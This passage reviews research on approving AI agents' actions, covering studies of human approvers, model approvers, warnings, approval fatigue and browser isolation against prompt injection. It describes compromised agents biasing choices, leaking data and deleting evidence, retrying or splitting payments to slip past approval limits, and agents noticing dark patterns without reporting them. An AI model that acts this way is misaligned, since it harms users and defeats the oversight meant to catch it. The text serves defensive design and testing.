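People who saw more evidence refused slightly more requests of every kind, but mostly they got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Nearly three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from the extra facts rather than the ledger's arrangement of them. The full log added both the user's restriction and the agent's history, so the study can't show which of the two helped. The restriction is much easier to display, and a builder could test it separately.

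The benefit of the last step, from the full log to the ledger, is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may have made no difference or raised the rate slightly. It had no advantage when a violation ran through several intermediate steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface.

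The participants were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than an approver would normally see. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the rates in the table still held, approvers using the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests than those using the short prompt, and would refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. The ledger's statements in the study were correct, but the monitor that would produce them in practice misses some violations. Hossain and colleagues say that a future study should test whether people catch a wrong statement.

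### An older test with bank customers

Some checks don't require any history. The approver only has to compare an account number with the one they meant to use. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied this kind of check in the online banking experiment mentioned earlier, in which customers had to check an account number in a text message from the bank.

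*Web banking risk down to human error* (iTnews) describes a study in which participants played customers of a simulated bank. About a fifth missed even the changes the researchers considered obvious, and most attacks that changed a single digit succeeded.

The study is old, and the participants were playing a role, not moving their own money. But they had accurate details on a separate device and only a simple comparison to make. Alzomai and colleagues also expected people to grow careless if they had to repeat the check for every payment. Banks normally assumed that customers were responsible for any payment confirmed with the code in the message, which the researchers thought unreasonable if many customers could not do the check properly.

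### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Approvers often watch an agent work before it asks them anything. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using 16 sites they built in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site had one dark pattern, which is a design that pushes or tricks people into a choice. A common example is a pre-ticked box that agrees to share the visitor's data.

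In the first phase, six agents attempted the tasks without supervision. Four were general language models connected to a browser: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial agents built to operate computers.

All six agents avoided being swayed by false urgency, shaming language and misleading claims about popularity, but usually by accident. An agent that takes the first or cheapest item will ignore a banner about how many people are buying another one. No agent explicitly recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks.

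The agents had more trouble when the page had already made a choice for them. All four general models left the data-sharing box ticked, and all four failed when a shop slipped an extra item into the cart. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 remarked on the ticked box but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed the duplicate item but checked out anyway. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better, but the failures still show why a builder can't assume that an agent will report everything it notices.

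Operator did best, avoiding the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopping to ask the user in the other five. Tang and colleagues therefore used it for the second phase, in which 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The participants did not know that the study was about manipulation. They watched recordings of Operator, not a live agent, and could pause or skip its actions. Letting the recording run counted as approval.

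The table shows how often people avoided the dark pattern in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Misleading demand to register | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

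In each of the other 11 tasks, people supervising Operator avoided the pattern more than 90% of the time. So they did worst on the tasks where Operator had judged that a person should decide. These were also the hardest tasks for people working alone, and supervision helped with four of the five. But even when Operator paused at the right moment, the person deciding often fell for the trick.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows better results in ten, equal results in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points. Supervisors also get credit for Operator's caution in this comparison, since a supervisor who approved everything would still have avoided most of the patterns.

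Supervision narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants said they noticed no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. One said the agent had clicked on an item and "I did not even see other ones." Two people looked only at the tab Operator had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. Another accepted its choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small.

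The display, which showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, added to the problem. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had chosen something. Most people supervised by waiting for a surprise, such as the agent accepting terms without scrolling through them, and then stopping the task, but they looked carefully when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

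An approval request that shows only the chosen item could narrow the user's attention in the same way. One participant wanted the agent to list its top three choices and let the user pick, which would at least show the user that there were alternatives.

### Faster reviews with more false confidence

A better display can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a browser.

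In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once and reviewed the agent's work. The agent and the person together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In one attempt, a participant was adding side dishes to a pizza order, and the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

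The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and the most when shown a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

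| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | -0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person had missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right. All three results are rough because the study had only 12 participants. They were also checking completed answers for honest mistakes, whereas an approver has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet and that someone may have disguised.

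A builder who measured only speed and user confidence would still have called this interface a success. The extra confidence isn't inevitable, since people in the ledger study were slightly better at judging their own accuracy with the ledger than with the log.

### Noticing a compromised agent

The largest study of how people respond to a compromised agent had 303 paid participants. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each participant three of nine tasks, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, planted text in a CV biased the agent's choice of job candidate. In another, an email assistant leaked personal information in a reply and then deleted the evidence.

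Participants saw one of three warnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

With the disclaimer, only 2.7% of people correctly identified the attack. The low rates with the alert are more troubling, because the software interrupted at the right moment and people still reported nothing unusual three quarters of the time.

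The paper is unclear about what the percentages count. It describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere says that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The lower rates may therefore count each task separately. The text also puts about 100 people in each warning group, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The study is good evidence that people rarely noticed attacks, but weaker evidence about which warning worked best.

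The alert helped most when people could easily check the problem. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed the problem rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In a travel task, the agent had inflated one company's price to favour another, and people could confirm this only by looking up the fare elsewhere. The share who noticed rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An approval request that flags a risk should therefore include the information the approver needs to check it, such as the address the user typed next to the one in the form.

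Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign that the system was protecting them. In the browser studies, people who had read about warnings similarly concluded that a page without one must be safe. IT professionals noticed the attack slightly less often than other participants with every warning, but the gaps were only three or four points and one group had just 21 professionals.

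These rates suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on users to notice a compromised agent without specific evidence. They don't predict how often someone would allow a harmful payment, because Li and colleagues did not ask people to approve particular actions.

### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers, using 23 harmful requests and 11 legitimate ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each request was presented in three forms: the agent's description alone, a trusted card that code had built from the action, and the same card with the agent's explanation attached.

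In the earlier example of a report emailed with a hidden blind copy, all 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy. One wrote, "The action matches the user's request exactly". All 15 refused when they saw the trusted card, which listed both recipients.

The models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted card. The table shows some of the individual results.

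| Model approver | Harmful requests caught from the description | Harmful requests caught from the card | Legitimate requests refused from the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 16% |

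The 30% reflects the evidence more than the models' judgement. One harmful request and one legitimate request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. When the description contained a clue, the models usually found it. They caught 96% of the requests involving a lookalike web address, because the agent had repeated the address in its description. Their weakest result with the card was 88%, on substituted values that looked plausible.

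The models refused 16% of legitimate requests, mostly because of the test materials. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text, and many models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of a report. These objections accounted for 88 of the 103 false refusals, and without them the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the models' success in catching attacks. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

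Adding the agent's explanation to the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Kodathala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve forbidden actions, so the facts on the card probably helped here. But the test had only 34 handmade requests, and no people judged them, so it can't show whether the models judged them better than people would have.

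Some products already use models to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests of the classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, including some in which the agent worked from browser screenshots. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% when a model approver reviewed its actions. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode's safeguards, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic commissioned the comparison,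 and OpenAI has since updated its approver.

### Habit

People approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. That could be reasonable, since most commands are safe. People look harder at other requests, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes.

To find out whether people were reading approval prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

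The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the approval fatigue described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. But some of the drop could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

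Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and it did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same experiment. The prompts also contained typed commands, which can be harder to read than a payee and an amount. The testers' unsafe approval rate of 86.4% is therefore not an estimate for browser agents. It was still much higher than the 55.0% in the worst group of the ledger study, where judging requests was the participants' only job and half of the requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers were working on something else, as most agent users are.

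Many users also avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow some commands without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### Repeated requests

An agent that doesn't get approval can ask again. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. When a compromised agent could send unlimited requests, it succeeded every time.

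The researchers' gateway, ASU, limits repeated requests by allowing one open card per session, merging identical retries, and locking the agent out after three refusals. With these limits in place, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The 95% interval for the default settings is wide, from 39% to 78%, because there were only 20 trials. The researchers could measure repeated requests within a run in seven existing agent runtimes, and none of them limited such requests.

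A little arithmetic explains why limits can't do more. If an approver wrongly allows each harmful request with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An approver who misses one harmful request in five, and sees three before the lockout, will allow at least one 49% of the time. With 20 requests, that rises to 99%. A limit reduces the number of requests, and a clearer card can reduce the chance of missing each one. If the approver missed only one in ten, the chance of allowing at least one of three would fall to 27%. These figures assume that each answer is independent. A real person might become suspicious at the second request or give in at the third, and the researchers had no human data to show which is more common.

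Kodathala and colleagues also simulated fatigue, in which each prompt makes the approver more likely to allow the next. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and 35% when it asked about everything. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these three policies depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, so a builder would have to measure fatigue in real approvers before relying on the ranking.

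## Choosing which actions need approval, and testing the approval step

People miss many misleading requests, and they probably miss more as the number of requests grows. A sceptic can therefore argue that a builder shouldn't rely on approval at all. On this view, if the page can shape the evidence, the builder should restrict what the agent can do, so that it can't cause much harm even when both the agent and the approver are misled.

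### The case for restricting the agent

A limit in code works the same way every time, whatever text a page contains. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) argue this for browser agents in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They expect models to get better at resisting planted instructions but never to offer guarantees. They also reject any strategy that relies on users paying attention, because earlier studies found that people overlook warnings and grow tired of permission prompts.

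OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. In OpenAI's analysis, an attack on an agent needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party). Without a sink, the attack fails even if the agent believes everything on the page.

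Approval prompts can also fail when they are too frequent or don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

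Defences that don't involve the user are improving too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests with attacks written by professional red-teamers. With no other safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the later Opus 5. When Anthropic added software that screens web content and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These were prompt injection attacks, so the results don't show how the system handles a form that contains no instructions but secretly sends data to the wrong place.

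OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, disables certain tools instead of asking the user about them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* reports that the setting makes agent mode unavailable and limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of pages. Users therefore have no agent actions to approve while the setting is on.

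### How Chrome restricts its agent

Chrome's developers wanted to keep the agent and limit it. In the design that Parker describes, an action passes through several checks:

1. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It keeps one list of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type.
2. The planning model reads the permitted pages and proposes an action.
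3. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content, so a page can't plant instructions in it directly.
4. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries again. After repeated failures it can return control to the user.
5. Before certain sensitive steps, Chrome asks the user.

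Fixed rules trigger some of these confirmations. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on its list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause", and Google is still improving the classifiers that recognise such actions.

The Verifiable Action Card doesn't ask for approval when an agent only visits an address, but a model could put private information into an address it makes up. Another fixed rule in Chrome covers this case by letting the model open only known, public addresses.

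The critic is a better approver than a model that has read the hostile page, but its judgement depends on the metadata, and Parker doesn't list the fields. If they describe the action by its label, the critic will see only a request to press "Save draft", which is what the user asked for. An action descriptor with the recipient and the amount would let the critic detect the transfer.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Google says the gating function doesn't see untrusted content, but the planning model that proposes origins to it has read the pages.

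Chrome's first version left out the read-only list. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests of seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, which found that Chrome's agent could read embedded frames from other origins. Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser could also read them.

### Keeping sites apart

Browsers normally stop a page from one origin from reading a page from another. This same-origin policy prevents a stranger's website from reading a bank account page open in the same browser. An agent that can read both pages can carry information between them, so the separation then depends on the agent resisting planted instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated such a leak in Atlas's agent mode. In Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the conditions for a leak but no planted instructions that worked.

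They propose isolating agents by origin, recording where all information came from, and limiting what can move between sites. They also want to restrict certain sensitive actions to real users, for example through a secure interface. They recommend that people avoid agentic browsers until browsers have better protections.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* proposes a simple version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation:

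- With no origin on the list, the agent can send requests freely.
- With one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

The rule is easy to enforce, but it would block many ordinary tasks. If a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the agent reads the invoice on the plumber's site and then can't open the bank's site. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a cart at a grocer's site. A builder who wants to support such tasks has to permit some flows between sites, and the user may have to decide which ones.

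In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a discussion among browser engineers, one participant proposed an "outer envelope" of fixed rules about where an agent can act, with other defences inside it. Another objected that a shop could still persuade an agent to choose a modestly overpriced product within the user's price limit. Since many people use the same agent, one successful trick could work on all of them. The first participant replied that an expensive sweater is less frightening than a shop that can read the user's email. Both points seem right, and they suggest using hard limits to prevent the worst outcomes and leaving smaller ones to other checks.

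A third participant suggested asking the user at the start of a task which accounts the agent may use, and logging the agent out of everything else. No page can have influenced the request at that point. But the user can only approve access, because nobody yet knows the recipient or the amount.

### What the current products restrict

The three companies' current help pages combine prohibitions, confirmations and handovers differently. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The entry on financial sites in the Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's separate safety page.

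| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a purchase | Prohibited | Asks | May hand the step to the user |
| Create an account | Prohibited | Asks | May hand the step to the user |
| Send a message | Depends on the user's settings | Asks | Asks |
| Delete data | Asks before permanent deletion | Asks | Asks |
| Enter sensitive information | Asks, but never handles card or ID data | Asks just before sending it | Asks before submitting a form |
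| Open a financial site | Asks | Asks about every new site by default | Asks if the site holds highly sensitive data |

OpenAI treats access to a site and approval of an action as separate decisions, so a user who gives the agent access to their bank's site has not approved a transfer. But the cloud browser's confirmation requests appear in the chat, where the agent can also write.

These pages describe how the companies intend their agents to behave, and some of the limits are less strict than they appear. Google warns that its agent may complete a purchase without permission. Anthropic's guide describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, but it also lists actions that require explicit permission in every mode. A builder who depends on one of these limits should test it.

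### Why the user still has to decide

Suppose an agent is about to send €80 to a plumber. The user may owe the money, or someone may have invented the invoice to commit fraud. The bank's site, the form and the amount can be identical in both cases, so a list of permitted sites can't separate them.

The user sometimes makes this decision in the original instruction. "Pay €80 to this account" specifies both the amount and the account, so trusted code can compare them with the outgoing payment. But people use agents partly to avoid looking up such details. "Pay the plumber's latest invoice" leaves the agent to find the account and the amount. A critic can judge whether paying a plumber fits the task, but not whether this is the right plumber. The user has to settle that, because no one else is entitled to.

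Prohibiting an agent from taking an action, such as making a purchase, leaves the user to decide and press the final button on the page. So does having the agent hand over the last step. This protects the user from an agent that has gone wrong but not from the page, because they see the "Save draft" button without a card describing the transfer. A builder who uses handovers should still show the trusted description of the pending action beside the page.

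### Sorting the actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to combine restriction with approval. Code first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The lists depend on whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

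Calling a web action "reversible" doesn't specify who can reverse it. A user can empty a shopping cart without anyone's help, but only the bank or the payee can return a payment, and the payee may be the attacker. Nobody can withdraw an email once the recipient has read it. A builder should therefore record who can undo each kind of action, and should not rely on the page for this information, since a hostile site can falsely promise free cancellation.

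The builder also has to check whether trusted code can describe the action. If it can't, an approval request only leaves the user to guess what the action will do.

| Action | Who can undo it | Can trusted code describe it? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item to a cart on a familiar site | The user | Usually | Allow |
| Book a room with free cancellation | The user, until a deadline | Partly, since the terms are on the server | Ask |
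| Pay a new payee | Perhaps the bank or the payee | Yes, if the form contains the payee and the amount | Ask |
| Email a file to an outsider | Nobody | Yes, though the file's origins need a separate record | Ask, or block confidential files |
| Permanently delete a file | Nobody | Yes | Ask or prohibit |
| Press a checkout button that sends only an order number | The merchant | No | Require a signed checkout, or hand over with a warning |
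| Run an unfamiliar site's tool that sends unreadable data | Unknown | No | Refuse |

Systems that limit single actions also need to limit totals. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that split a payment into small pieces. It succeeded every time without a combined limit, but never when their gateway required a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

Code, not the model, should apply the rules for which actions need approval. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested how well models follow a standing policy on when to ask, and found that they acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. But if a rule exists only in the model's instructions, text the model reads later could still lead it to break that rule.

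### Asking about everything, nothing or a few things

In the fatigue simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, the attack success rate was 0.62 when the system never asked for approval, 0.35 when it asked about everything and 0.31 when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of that 0.31, 0.25 came from actions that the policy allowed without a request, and only about 0.06 came from requests that the approver wrongly allowed. The approver did much better with fewer requests, but attacks through unchecked actions offset nearly all of that gain. A builder could try to recover it by restricting those actions instead of asking about them.

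The fatigue settings are assumed, so the simulation can't show which policy is best, and a study of real people points the other way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the reviews to a model. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

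The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that answered every request (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

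Fewer requests did not make these users more careful. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts. Yan compared three whole designs, so the study doesn't show why the rules did badly. The unwanted actions also came from the agent itself, not from a hostile page. The study still suggests that builders should settle the clear cases themselves, because users given the choice will mostly put off deciding.

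### How to test the approval step

Someone assessing an approval step can work through five stages. The early stages take little effort, and if the approval step fails one of them, there is no need to run the later stages until the builder has fixed the problem.

1. Trace every field in the request to its source. For each item of evidence, find the code that produced it and everyone who could have changed its input. On a test site, the assessor can alter one thing at a time, such as a button's label or a form's payee, and watch which parts of the request change. If the description of the action changes with the label alone, the page is writing that part of the request.

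2. Compare what the request displayed with what the server received. Irshad and colleagues scored attacks this way, and Kodathala and colleagues read results from a mock ledger. The assessor should save the screen, the answer and the server's record for every trial, and include pages that change after the approver answers.

3. Include legitimate tasks. Some should look slightly odd, like a first payment to a new payee or a bill whose amount the user never stated, because those are the ones a strict system will wrongly refuse. The messages and files should contain realistic text. The assessor should also count requests per task. In the legitimate AgentDojo tasks that Kodathala and colleagues ran, the average was 0.75.

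4. Report unsafe approvals and false refusals together. As Hossain and colleagues point out, an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate simply by making people refuse everything. The assessor should separately report harmful actions that never triggered a request. They don't count towards the unsafe approval rate, so a system that rarely asks could have an excellent rate and still let most attacks through.

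5. Test with real people. They should have another job to do, not know that the test concerns approvals, and see harmful requests only rarely.

The last stage needs more people than most studies have had. If each participant sees one harmful request, an assessor needs about 110 people to estimate an unsafe approval rate near 24% to within 8 percentage points. Comparing two good interfaces takes far more people. The assessor would need about 460 for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the full log (32.5%) and the ledger (24.2%) at the usual 5% significance threshold. Showing each participant several harmful requests would reduce these numbers, but participants would learn to expect such requests.

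### What the rates mean for 1,000 requests

The ledger study's rates come from a test in which half of the requests were harmful. To estimate what those rates would mean in use, an assessor has to assume a more realistic share. Suppose 1% of requests, or 10 in every 1,000, are harmful. That figure is an assumption, and so is the idea that people would behave the same way when harmful requests are rare.

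Write *N* for the number of requests, *p* for the harmful share, *u* for the unsafe approval rate and *r* for the false refusal rate. Then

harmful requests approved = *N* × *p* × *u*

legitimate requests refused = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *r*

The table applies the ledger study's rates.

| Per 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful | Short prompt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 10 × 66/120 = 5.5 | 10 × 29/120 = 2.4 |
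| Legitimate requests refused | 990 × 10/120 = about 83 | 990 × 17/120 = about 140 |
| Share of refusals that stop a harmful request | 5% | 5% |

The ledger causes about 19 more false refusals for each extra harmful action it prevents. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would empty a bank account and a false refusal wastes a minute, but not if the worst outcome is an unwanted newsletter. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful requests. If 10% of requests were harmful, the ledger would cause fewer than two extra false refusals for each harmful action prevented.

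Rules that let some actions through without a request can reduce the number of legitimate requests refused, but they are useful only if they are accurate. Suppose they allow 700 of the 990 legitimate actions. Approvers using the ledger would then refuse about 41 legitimate requests instead of 140. If the same rules also let through four of the ten harmful actions, approvers would see the other six and allow about 1.5 of them. In total, 5.5 harmful actions would get through, the same as with the short prompt and no rules.
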